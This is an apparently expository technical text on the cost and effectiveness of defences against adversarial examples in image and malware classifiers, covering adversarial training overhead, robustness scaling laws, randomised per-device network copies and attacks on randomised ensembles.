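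The right base classifier for measuring overhead depends on the vendor's situation. If a network is already in use, that network is the base classifier, and new weights of the same size add no overhead. But this replacement fails the quality requirement in the 2019 paper by Potdevin and colleagues, who wanted a defence to preserve 98 or 99% of the base classifier's right answers. A robust network with 87.35% clean accuracy can preserve at most 94% of the right answers of a network with 93.02%. On ImageNet, replacing ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained copy lowers clean accuracy from 76.5% to 64.0%, so it preserves at most 84%. For a new product, the fair base classifier is the smallest ordinary network that meets the accuracy target, and the overhead of adversarial training is then well above 1.

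The measured loss of accuracy also depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench with several ordinary baselines. On ImageNet, the robust networks averaged 17.9 percentage points less clean accuracy than the best ordinary network, 9.5 less than the median one and 8.5 less than ordinary networks of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, the gaps were 12.0, 11.4 and 7.6 points. The comparison with the same architecture is the most informative about adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary networks are often very large and use additional data.

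*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) allows a more direct comparison, since it trains the same three networks both normally and for robustness. Normal training gave clean accuracies of 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7%. RobustBench lists clean accuracies of 72.3%, 74.0% and 73.8% for the robust versions, which are 8 to 9 points lower.

Adversarially trained networks can also be less accurate than ordinary ones in fog. In a test in RobustBench's documentation, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, the ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption, so fog is an unfavourable case, though one that would matter to a carmaker.

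### How much robustness extra size buys

In a 2021 project, Gowal and colleagues trained three of the networks in RobustBench on generated images. The smallest, of the ResNet-18 type, has 11 million weights and a robust accuracy of 58.5%. The next has 36.5 million weights and reaches 63.4%, and the largest has 267 million and reaches 66.1%. The first increase in size, about threefold, added 4.9 percentage points, while the second, about sevenfold, added only 2.7.

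Better training has achieved as much without enlarging the network. The best WideResNet-28-10 from 2019 in these tables has a robust accuracy of 59.5%, and one from a 2023 paper has 67.7%. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) point out in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that a larger single network can also replace a deterministic boosted ensemble, which needs four to five times the computation.

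Bartoldson and colleagues studied the effect of scale more systematically. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results. For images of perfect quality, the formula is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images and E the loss that remains however large both become. The fit implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training budget. The WideResNet-82-8, with less than a third of the weights, beat it by 0.9 points using the same amount of training computation.

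A vendor can go further and train a smaller network for longer. According to the fit, halving the size of the most compute-efficient network requires only about 10% more training computation. The WideResNet-94-16 learned from 500 million images at 27 forward passes each, so its training took as much computation as 13.5 billion predictions. If the 10% figure holds for this network, halving it would add the equivalent of 1.35 billion predictions to training and save half the arithmetic of every later prediction. The saving would exceed the extra training computation after 2.7 billion images, or 27 on each of 100 million phones.

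Scale alone will not make a network fully robust, because the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take 10³⁰ operations, several hundred million times as many as their best network needed. Part of the remaining 10% is due to invalid test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had got wrong, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. If people correctly labelled every image that the network did, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be about 90.5%.

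The record has barely moved since. The networks in Bunzel's 2026 survey date from 2024 or earlier. Bunzel ranks a network called MeanSparse first, with 75.28% accuracy, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10%, behind the network from Bartoldson and colleagues. The lower figure probably comes from a stronger attack, since RobustBench is meant to report the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that each tenfold increase in weights lowers the attack success rate by about 13 percentage points, largely regardless of training method. However, its attacks were random perturbations, masks, inserted objects and common corruptions, none of which uses the network's gradients. Training method matters a great deal under gradient attacks, as the ordinary WideResNet's 0.00% shows.

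In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed public data on text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models. The adversarial training needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, so a model ten times as large needed about 4 times as much. Its original training took ten times as much compute. On this evidence, the relative overhead in training shrinks as models grow. However, this result is for a fixed target, and the earlier study that produced the data found that attacks improve faster with scale than adversarial training does.

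### A lower bound on network size

There is a theoretical reason to expect robust networks to be large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, describe robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

A small L means that a small change to the image can only slightly change the output. About n weights are enough to fit n training examples. Bubeck and Sellke proved that a function with p weights that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have

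L ≥ c · √(nd/p)

where c depends on the noise and on how closely the function fits it, and also hides logarithmic factors. With p = n weights, L is at least of the order of √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values. Keeping L constant requires p to be of the order of nd, or d times as many weights.

The proof first shows that a single function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so p has to be at least about nd/L² for any of them to have a reasonable chance of matching the labels. Rearranging this gives the law, which is that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

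The theorem has three assumptions:

- A small change in the weights changes the function only slightly, and the weights are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and so do mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels contain noise, and the network fits them more closely than the noise should allow, so it has partly memorised them.

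Under these conditions, about nd parameters are also enough. A function can fit n training points by placing a smooth bump around each one, which requires storing each point's d coordinates and its label, or n(d + 1) numbers in total.

Compared with the smallest network that can fit the data, smooth fitting has a memory overhead factor of about d. This factor is not constant in image size, since doubling an image's height and width multiplies d by four. But no vendor uses such a small network. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 730 times as many weights as CIFAR-10 has training images. If the deployed network already has about nd weights, the law requires no extra memory. The law sets a minimum only for the number of weights, counting a shared weight once, and not for the time per image.

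A large network is not automatically robust, because the law gives only a necessary condition and doesn't guarantee that training will find a smooth function. The law also doesn't cover every way of training. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network has 366 million weights, whereas 500 million training images of 3,072 values each would put nd at 1.5 trillion. This doesn't contradict the law, because a network that sees each image only a few times has little opportunity to memorise noisy labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early could avoid the law's conclusion.

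Their estimates for real images, which they call highly speculative, depend on the choice of d. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the effective dimension of photographs is much lower than the number of colour values. Assuming it is a few orders of magnitude lower, they calculate that a robust ImageNet network needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ weights, or 40 to 400 GB at four bytes each. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With their count of 14 million images, nd would then be only 560 million, within the range of the robust networks that already existed in 2021.

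According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), researchers have extended the law of robustness from squared error to a family of losses that includes the usual ones for classification. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the inputs and concludes that on the order of n weights may then be enough. Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, so the factor of d can't be used to predict how many weights a robust network needs for them.

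### Pruning and quantisation

Pruning removes weights that contribute little, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Both could reduce the memory a robust network needs. RobustBench includes a pruned WideResNet-28-10 called HYDRA, with 88.98% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. An unpruned network of the same architecture from the previous year has 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy, so pruning seems to have lowered robust accuracy by about 2 points. The saving in time may be small, because many chips can't skip the scattered zeros that pruning leaves.

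Storing the WideResNet-82-8 with 8 bits per weight instead of 32 would reduce it from 316 MB to 79 MB, which could make it small enough to fit on a device. The overhead factor would stay the same, because the vendor could quantise the ordinary ResNet-18 as well, from 45 MB to 11 MB.

Bubeck and Sellke's law applies to both techniques. In a version for networks with many zero weights, the number of nonzero weights replaces p, the total number of weights, apart from a logarithmic factor. A network with p weights of b bits each can represent at most 2^(pb) functions, so the same proof sets a minimum for the total number of bits. The law also applies to distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one.

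### Comparing the cost of training with the cost of attack

Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Umeå University, judges a network by what it costs to build compared with what it costs to attack. Meyers argues that robust accuracy is a poor guide to safety, partly because even the weakest safety standards would require millions of test samples to verify a network in this way. The thesis measures the attacker's cost as

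time to failure = total attack time / number of failures

Meyers's Training Rate and Survival Heuristic (TRASH) compares the resources needed to build a model with those needed to attack it successfully. If building the model takes far more than breaking it, a developer can reject the design early. Meyers also reports that attackers can often produce adversarial examples in linear time, which gives them a computational advantage over defenders. He further reports that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without reducing accuracy.

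By a rough calculation, training the WideResNet-94-16 took 42 million times as much compute as an attacker needs to cause one wrong label. An attack with 40 steps takes about 80 forward passes per image and succeeds on about a quarter of images, so the attacker needs about 320 passes per wrong label. Training took 13.5 billion passes. With ordinary training on the same images, the ratio would have been 19 million, because training would have taken 1.5 billion passes and the attack would have succeeded almost every time, at 80 passes per wrong label.

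By this simple ratio, adversarial training makes matters worse, because it multiplies the computation needed for training by 9 and the computation needed for a successful attack by only 4. A weakness of the ratio as a way to choose between defences is that it ignores how often each computation is done. The vendor trains once for all users, while the attacker must repeat the attack for every image. The average also hides the images on which the attack fails however long it runs, and resisting attack on those images is the main benefit of a robust network.

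The ratio is more useful when a vendor answers each new attack by retraining. Meyers considers this infeasible for models that are expensive to train. Measurements in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) suggest that smaller networks can be updated with a moderate amount of extra training. Training a classifier against ℓ2 changes took 8.35 hours. Its robust accuracy was 69.7% against those changes but 2.1% against an attack that shifts pixels instead of recolouring them. Training a new network against both attacks took about 23.7 hours. Fine-tuning the existing one for 4 hours raised its accuracy against shifted pixels to 58.7% but lowered its accuracy against ℓ2 changes to 57.1%.

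## Giving each installation its own random copy

A vendor who ships an adversarially trained network ships the same weights to everyone, so an attacker who finds an image that fools one device can use it on all of them. To limit this, a vendor can give each installation its own random variant of the network. The attacker may still fool some devices, but the same image should fail on many others. Potdevin and colleagues compare this aim to that of address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places a program at random locations in memory.

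An attacker who exploits a memory error usually replaces an address that the program is about to jump to with the address of code that will do harm. As Szekeres and colleagues explain, the attacker has to know where that code is. Without ASLR, an address found on one machine works on every other. ASLR puts code and data in different places on different machines, so a jump to the copied address normally lands in the wrong place and crashes the program.

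The comparison with ASLR overstates how much random copies protect a neural network. An attack on a program protected by ASLR needs one particular address, whereas an adversarial image works on any copy that misclassifies it, and copies with similar weights tend to misclassify the same images. Adding noise to every weight makes the number of possible copies enormous, but that doesn't help if most of them misclassify the same image. Failed attacks are also harder to notice, because an adversarial image that fails gets the right label, while a failed attack on a program may cause a crash that alerts someone.

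### How far one image spreads

For a population of n installations and a fraction q between 0 and 1, Potdevin and colleagues define robustness as

R(d, q, n) = (number of adversarial examples that fool at least ⌊q · n⌋ of the n installations) / (number of adversarial examples)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With q = 0.5 and n = 128, R is the share of examples that fool 64 or more installations. Lower values are better. A deterministic defence has the same R however large the population is.

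They computed R for up to 128 installations, with q at 0.5, 0.8, 0.95, 0.99 and 1. They used adversarial images from the same six attacks on the undefended VGG19 as in their other tests. For all the defences, the share of images that fooled most or all of the installations fell clearly as the number of installations grew. The weaker noise settings, which keep quality above 0.99, were enough against most attacks. The researchers thought stronger noise was worth considering only against L-BFGS or when q was 0.5 or below. However, some values of R did not approach zero, and the researchers expect that some adversarial images are "quite immune to the randomization".

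Two details of the formula make the results look slightly better than they are. Because of rounding, q = 0.99 means 126 of 128 installations but only one of two. Part of the fall at small n therefore comes from the threshold getting stricter as n grows. The formula also counts an installation as fooled only if it gives the label the attacker intended, so any other wrong label counts as a success for the defence, even though the attacks accepted any wrong label.

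The efficacy figures give a rough check on R. A single network with 5% relative noise had an efficacy of 0.11 against L-BFGS, so the average L-BFGS image made 89% of such networks give a wrong answer. If a share x of the images fools at least half of the installations, and the rest fool fewer than half, the average can't exceed x + (1 − x)/2. An average of 0.89 therefore requires at least 78% of L-BFGS images to fool half of the installations or more. Potdevin and colleagues call the robustness of these networks promising even against L-BFGS. That can be true only if q is near 1 or if many of the wrong answers were not the label the attacker intended.

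### Why a falling R can mislead

Suppose that an image fools each copy independently with probability 0.3. The table shows what happens in populations of different sizes.

| Installations | Average number fooled | Chance of fooling at least half | Chance of fooling at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 15% | 97% |
| 32 | 9.6 | 1.4% | 99.999% |
| 128 | 38.4 | 0.0002% | practically 100% |

If an image has an independent 30% chance of fooling each of 128 installations, the chance that it fools at least half of them is about 1 in 600,000, so R at q = 0.5 would be practically zero. The chance that it fools none is 0.7¹²⁸, or about 1 in 10²⁰. The defence therefore looks nearly perfect by the first measure and useless by the second, although in both cases the image fools an average of 30% of devices, or 300,000 out of a million phones.

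The right measure depends on what the attacker wants. This image would fail to disable most of a carmaker's fleet at once. But someone who puts a sticker on a road sign to cause a crash needs only one car to misread it, and would have a 97% chance of that after ten cars with different copies had passed. An attacker trying to get past one particular face-recognition gate would have a 30% chance, however many other copies exist.

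As n grows, the fraction of installations that an image fools approaches that image's probability, p, and R approaches the share of images whose p is above q. A larger population gives a more precise estimate of R, but it doesn't make the devices safer. Potdevin and colleagues were surprised that good results appeared at values of n far below the number of phones or cars a vendor might ship to. This is less surprising if n works like the sample size in a survey.

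At q = 1, R can approach zero when the defence hardly works. An image that fools each copy with probability 0.99 fools all of 128 copies with probability 0.28, and all of 1,000 copies with probability 0.00004. R would fall steeply although the image still fooled 99% of the devices. Publishing the distribution of p over the images, starting with its average and highest values, would be more informative.

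Assuming independence is also generous to the defence. Suppose instead that 10% of the adversarial images fool every copy and the other 90% fool each copy with probability 0.3. R then can't fall below 0.10 for any q, however many installations there are. The attacker can also find out which images belong to the 10%. In the 2019 threat model, the attacker knows the base network and how the defence works, so they can make five copies with their own seeds and keep only the images that fool all five. An image from the other 90% passes this test with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so about 98% of the images that pass will fool every copy. Keeping the real devices' seeds secret doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need them.

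The 2019 experiment did not include such an attacker. Besides filtering, the attacker could design the image to fool many simulated copies at once, for example with expectation over transformation.

### What a population costs

If each installation draws its noise once and keeps it, the overhead factor is 1 for both time and memory. By Potdevin and colleagues' efficiency criterion, this is the lowest overhead a randomised defence could have.

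The vendor has more to pay for, starting with testing. A vendor that ships one network can test it thoroughly before release, but if each device draws its own noise, the vendor can't test the networks its customers will use before release. Testing a million copies on the 35,104 images of the 2019 experiment would take 35 billion passes, or about 400 days on one graphics card at an assumed 1,000 images per second. A large company could afford that, but it would have to repeat the tests for every update.

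Testing a sample is much less work, but it can miss rare failures. If a vendor tests 300 random copies and finds no bad one, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of copies are bad. In a population of ten million, that still allows for almost 100,000 bad copies. A better solution might be for each device to classify a few hundred labelled images after installation and draw a new random copy if it makes too many mistakes. This adds a few hundred passes per device and catches clearly defective copies, but not small losses of accuracy.

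Errors also become harder to investigate. When a customer reports that a car misread a sign, the vendor or an outside auditor needs that car's seed to reproduce the mistake. A list of 32-byte seeds for 100 million devices takes only 3.2 GB, but anyone who steals it can rebuild every copy. Deleting the seeds removes that risk, but then the only way to reproduce an error is to get the weights off the device.

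*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) describes how a vendor might manage such secrets. Its defence, PARDEF, protects stored weights from tampering by reordering and rescaling each layer with a secret key, which can differ for every device. A key takes up tens of kilobytes for a small ResNet and up to almost a megabyte for the transformers tested. A protected environment generates the key, and the device receives it only after proving its identity. The vendor can replace a key without retraining the network, and a version tag makes the device refuse outdated keys. At 50 KB per key, ten million devices would need 500 GB of storage, which is inexpensive, but the vendor has to run the whole system securely for as long as the devices are in use.

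### A different copy for every buyer

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, studied a seller who gives every buyer a slightly different network. One malicious buyer can send about a million queries to their own copy and see the labels, but gets only one or a few attempts on a victim's copy. For example, the buyer might experiment on their own car for weeks and then alter a road sign on the victim's route.

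The most obvious way to make different copies is to train each one from scratch with a different seed, which takes the same amount of training for each additional copy. Other methods train the copies together and penalise attacks that carry over from one to another. The computation these methods need grows quadratically, since m copies form m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Six copies form 15 pairs, and a thousand form almost 500,000. The two joint methods that Zhang and colleagues cite produced two and six networks.

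Two methods leave the trained weights unchanged and modify the output. The first adds scores from a small component, called an attractor, to the network's scores. The attractor compares the image with secret random patterns, which differ for each buyer, and its scores rise and fall steeply with tiny changes to the image. An attacker who searches their own copy for the nearest misclassified image tends to follow these slopes. The slopes are elsewhere on the victim's copy, so the resulting image has little effect there. The second method adds a shuffled version of the network's class scores to the output. To make the network reject "stop sign", the attacker may also have to lower the score of an unrelated class, which differs from copy to copy.

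The table shows how often an image that fooled the attacker's copy also fooled the victim's. The tests used German traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset) and CIFAR-10. The HopSkipJump and GeoDA attacks use only the network's final label.

| How the copies differ | HopSkipJump, traffic signs | HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | GeoDA, CIFAR-10 | Seller's cost per copy | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
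| Separate training | 7.0% | 5.8% | 27.0% | 3,800 s of training, 78 MB | none |
| Shuffled scores | 19.8% | 34.0% | 20.5% | almost none | almost none |
| Attractors | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.2% | 2 KB | 0.4 ms |
| Separate training and attractors | 0.1% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 3,800 s of training, 78 MB | 0.4 ms |

The abstract gives 6.5% rather than 7.0% for separate training on traffic signs. Either way, attractors did much better, and they required far less time and storage from the seller. Training a million copies separately would take 120 years on one graphics card, and storing them would take 78 TB, whereas the secrets for a million attractors fit in 2 GB. The overhead falls on the buyers instead, because the attractor adds 0.4 milliseconds to an ordinary pass of 3.5 milliseconds. This overhead factor of 1.11 is slightly above the 10% limit for widely adopted protections.

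Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 also falls a little, from 96.3% to 94.5% with attractors and to 94.0% with shuffled scores. Accuracy varies more between shuffled copies, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, compared with 0.2 for the attractors. If the shuffled copies' accuracies follow a normal distribution, about 1,350 buyers in a million would get a copy more than 3 points worse than average.

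The low replication rates probably depend on the choice of attacks. HopSkipJump and GeoDA, like some of the attacks in the 2019 experiment, search for the smallest change that causes an error. Images pushed further past the class boundary would probably fool other copies more often. In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and attacked one of them. The other still classified 88% of the images correctly when they came from DeepFool, which makes minimal changes, but only 15% when they came from a Carlini-Wagner attack that made much larger ones.

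### Buyers who pool their copies

A malicious buyer can also buy several copies under different names. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack in which such a buyer averages the outputs of all the copies, runs DeepFool on the average, and keeps only images that fool every copy. They assumed the buyer had also worked out the weights. The attractors in different copies point in different directions, so averaging partly cancels them out and leaves the network that all the copies share. The attack's success rate against a new victim rose roughly linearly with the number of copies.

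Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, sought to stop this rise. They measured how much the original network and the attractor each contributed to the change in the score, and found that when an image started near a class boundary, the attack tended to cross the original network's boundary and avoid the attractor. They therefore vary the attractor's weight with the gap between the two highest class scores. If the gap is small, the weight is large, but limited so that accuracy on such images falls by only about half a percentage point. If the gap is large, the weight can be almost large enough to change the answer. In between, it stays close to zero. An attack that moves in small steps then has to follow slopes that keep changing.

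With these adaptive attractors, the success rate of the averaging attack levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 copies. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.1%, higher than with fixed attractors. A second attack walks along the boundary while keeping the image adversarial for every copy. Its success rate rose more slowly than with fixed attractors, but the researchers could test only up to ten copies and could not tell whether it would level off.

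The 15% may also be too optimistic. The defence misdirects the attacker's search, and Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defences they examined that relied on misleading gradients. The attractor is a separate component whose output the program adds to that of the original network. A buyer who has worked out all the weights, as the collusion test assumes, could easily remove the attractor and directly attack the original network, which every other buyer's copy also contains.

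### Networks with keys

In Sitatapatra, Shumailov and colleagues build the difference into the network during training. Each network has a secret key made up of a threshold and the coefficients of a polynomial. After every filter layer, a detector applies the polynomial to the layer's output values and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the threshold. Training penalises results above the threshold, so ordinary images rarely cause an alarm. A second component, the guard, strengthens some channels of the layer's output and weakens others by factors that also depend on the key. An image made to fool a network with one key should then either fail to fool a network with another key or set off its detector.

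The extra arithmetic was 0.64% for a mid-sized network, 5.40% for ResNet-18 and 7.45% for LeNet5, a small digit classifier. These are operation counts rather than timings, but even if the true overhead were somewhat higher, it would be close to the 10% limit.

The detector provided most of the protection against strong attacks. When one keyed ResNet-18 was given Carlini-Wagner images made to fool another, it classified 21% of them correctly, compared with 15% for networks without keys, but its detector flagged 95.5% of them. The developers had tuned the detector to flag fewer than 1% of ordinary images. It rarely flagged images from weaker attacks. It caught 0.3% of those made with projected gradient descent, and the network classified 61% of them correctly. The attacks aimed only to cause wrong labels, so an attacker who also tried to keep the layers' outputs small might avoid detection.

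Keys also have to be different enough from each other. In a test on LeNet5 with two keys that differed in a single coefficient, adversarial images made on one network worked almost as well on the other, though not in reverse. There are therefore far fewer useful keys than possible polynomials, and each key requires a new training run. Shumailov and colleagues consider individual keys impractical for devices that sell for a few dollars. They suggest a separate key for each bank that buys security cameras and perhaps several dozen families of networks for the mass market, as some makers of pay-TV smartcards have done.

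A few dozen families may protect devices almost as well as a million separately trained networks. With 48 families, suppose an image that fools one also fools each of the others 7% of the time, the rate for separately trained traffic-sign networks. The image then fools 1/48 + 47/48 × 0.07, or about 9%, of all devices on average, compared with 7% for a million different networks. Training takes about two days on one card for 48 networks and 120 years for a million. Testing and auditing 48 networks is also realistic. The main disadvantage is that an attacker who buys 48 devices may own a copy from most of the families.

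Different copies can also help identify the attacker. Sitatapatra trained a separate classifier to recognise which of four keyed networks an adversarial image came from. The classifier was right 72% of the time for the single-step attack and 40% for a mixture of attacks, compared with 25% for guessing. This is too unreliable to accuse anyone, but a vendor could use it to decide which family to replace first.

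### Keeping the copies secret

All these schemes assume that the attacker can't obtain the victim's copy, and most make further assumptions. This is a problem on phones because attackers can unpack an app with standard tools and extract the network inside, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*. Their defence, VeilNN, gives each user a network with a different structure and weights. It does this without retraining, by inserting extra units whose effects cancel out, splitting and merging layers, and slightly perturbing the weights.

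How well VeilNN works depends on which network the attacker has. Adversarial images made on one user's copy fooled other users' copies 45.5% of the time, while those made on the original network fooled users' copies 80.0% of the time. The second rate is higher because each copy differs from the original in its own way, so the copies resemble the original more than they resemble each other. Even when the attacker has only a user's copy, the defence stops only about half of the attacks, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

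This is a serious problem for the 2019 defences, because Potdevin and colleagues let their attacker read the original weights. The defence arrives as a patch, so anyone who saved the app beforehand has the original network anyway, and the vendor can't take it back. A vendor who wants to keep the original secret has to randomise the copies from the first release.

Even then, the attacker may be able to reconstruct the original. If each copy has independent noise with standard deviation σ on its weights, averaging the weights of k copies reduces the standard deviation to σ/√k, or a tenth of σ for a hundred copies. VeilNN changes the layers as well as the weights, partly to prevent this kind of comparison between devices.

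An attacker who reads the perturbed weights from one device can attack that device without knowing its seed, and is in the same position as a malicious buyer when attacking the others. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the hardware hides the weights, for instance in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that even the device's owner can't read. Older phones may lack a suitable one, and if the network runs more slowly inside it, the slowdown adds to the defence's overhead.

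A network on a company's own servers is easier to keep secret. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Magika, a network that Gmail used to decide which malware scanner should check an attachment. Google had published the weights Gmail used. By changing 13 bytes per file, the researchers got 90% of files past the network without damaging them. They then tested a copy trained with a different, secret seed. In a simpler test that ignored whether the files still worked, changing ten bytes fooled this copy 35% of the time, compared with 90% for the published network.

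The secret seed did not help for long. The researchers trained several substitutes on similar data and looked for changes that fooled all of them. These changes worked almost as often as a direct attack. The researchers had neither the secret weights nor access to another copy, so a population of separately trained networks would be vulnerable to the same method. Google eventually deployed a defence that uses a secret key to prepare the file's bytes before the network processes them. Against this version, an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

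A secret can support a mathematical guarantee if the defender is willing to run many networks. In Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, the secret is a table that splits the classes at random into two groups, with a new split for each of M small classifiers. One might learn to separate cats and lorries from dogs and ships, for example. Each class then has its own pattern of M yes-or-no answers. The program returns the class with the closest pattern, or no answer if more than a fraction r of the classifiers disagree with it. Suppose that any change the attacker chooses fails to flip a randomly chosen classifier with probability at least δ. The attacker's chance of causing a wrong answer is then below

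exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²)

For δ = 0.3 and r = 0.05, this is 14% with 100 classifiers and 0.005% with 500.

The proof depends on δ, which Shi and colleagues can only estimate by experiment. It also covers only attackers who choose all their queries in advance, and it assumes nobody sees the individual classifiers' answers. An attacker who owns the device could break both conditions. Running hundreds of classifiers for each image would also remove the main advantage of a population, which is that each device runs only one network.

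According to Szekeres and colleagues, leaks of memory contents are the main way around ASLR, and they work even when guessing an address is hopeless. A program usually gets new addresses when it restarts, so a leaked address soon becomes useless, whereas leaked weights from a fixed draw of noise stay valid until someone replaces them. A device could draw new noise every night with less arithmetic than it takes to classify one image. But it would also have to store the original weights, which take another 575 MB for VGG19, and anyone who could read the perturbed copy could probably read the original too.

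## Random draws compared with a single deterministic defence

A fixed draw protects a device only while its weights stay secret. A fresh draw for every image avoids this weakness, because an attacker who has read everything on the device still can't predict the next draw. The simplest way to do this is a random-choice ensemble. It stores as many networks as a voting ensemble but runs only one per image, so its overhead factor for time is about 1.

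Random choice is worthwhile if it protects as well as a vote, but it wastes memory if one deterministic network protects better. Since 2020, some results have supported random choice and others a single deterministic network.

### Why a mixture can beat a single classifier

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) modelled the problem as a game between a defender who chooses a classifier and an attacker who knows the choice. They proved that, in their setting, for any deterministic classifier there is a random mixture of two classifiers that does better.

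To build the mixture, the defender finds the best attack on h₁ and chooses as h₂ the best classifier for the images this attack produces. h₂ then correctly classifies images that the attack has pushed just across h₁'s boundary. If the defender uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise, an attack that always worked against h₁ alone now works with probability α.

The attacker can now target h₂ as well, so the mixture helps only if it prevents more attacks than it adds. In an illustrative example from Pinot and colleagues, an attacker can fool a simple classifier on 8 points. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents 5 attacks and creates 4, leaving 7. An even mixture leaves 2 attacks that always work and 9 that work half the time, an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

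The proof relies on the attacker losing λ points for every image changed, a penalty that represents limited computing power or the risk of detection. The theorem requires α to be greater than both λ and 1 − λ. An attack that fools only h₂ succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is less than λ, so the attacker loses points on average by making it.

The same condition limits the guaranteed benefit. With λ = 0.1, α must exceed 0.9, so attacks that always worked against h₁ still work more than 90% of the time. As the penalty λ on attacks approaches zero, so does the guaranteed benefit. The theorem also assumes two classes and an attacker who doesn't randomise.

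The experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. Pinot and colleagues used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and, for the other 20%, a second network trained on adversarial images made against the first. On CIFAR-10, the mixture classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for the first network alone. The attack accounted for both networks and the exact probability of using each, so it looked properly adaptive.

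### The attack that reversed the result

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the attack was too weak because it followed the gradient of the average error, as expectation over transformation does. Suppose that brightening an image by a certain amount fools one network and darkening it by the same amount fools the other. The two gradients cancel out and the attack leaves the image unchanged, although either change would fool the ensemble half the time.

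For linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that an attack following the average gradient targets an imaginary classifier that lies between the real ones. A change that fools it may fool none of the real ones. Restarting the attack from ten random points didn't fix this, and the mixture's measured accuracy rose slightly.

Their own attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time. For each network, it estimates the direction of the nearest boundary and adds a step in that direction to the current change, just large enough to cross the boundary. It keeps the new change only if the ensemble's average accuracy doesn't rise. It repeats the whole round several times. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

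| Network design | Single adversarially trained network | Mixture, average-gradient attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

The mixtures had seemed 9 to 15 percentage points better than a single network but were actually 3 to 6 points worse. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities of choosing each network, the best policy under ARC was to use the first network every time.

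They also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each correctly classified about 87% of the images made to fool one of the others. A random choice among the three had a robust accuracy of 43.4% under the average-gradient attack but only 14.9% under ARC. Networks can resist each other's adversarial examples and still share many images that fool two or three of them at once, which an attacker can find by searching for them directly. For the same reason, the low replication rates that Zhang and colleagues measured between buyers' copies may not mean that few images fool several copies at once.

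### When mixing two networks helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) worked out exactly when a random choice between two networks is worthwhile. Let η₁ and η₂ be the networks' adversarial risks, the share of images on which the attacker can fool each network when it is used alone (1 minus its robust accuracy). Let P be the share of images for which the attacker can fool each network separately but not both with the same change.

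The other vulnerable images fall into three groups. For a share b, one change fools both networks. For a share c the attacker can fool only the first network, and for a share e only the second. If the device uses the first network with probability α, the risk is

P · max(α, 1 − α) + b + c · α + e · (1 − α)

As α varies, this traces two straight lines that meet at α = ½, so the lowest point is at ½ or at one of the ends. An even split gives

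risk = ½ (η₁ + η₂ − P)

and beats the better network alone exactly when

P > |η₁ − η₂|

If the condition fails, the device should always use the better network. No uneven split can ever be the only best choice.

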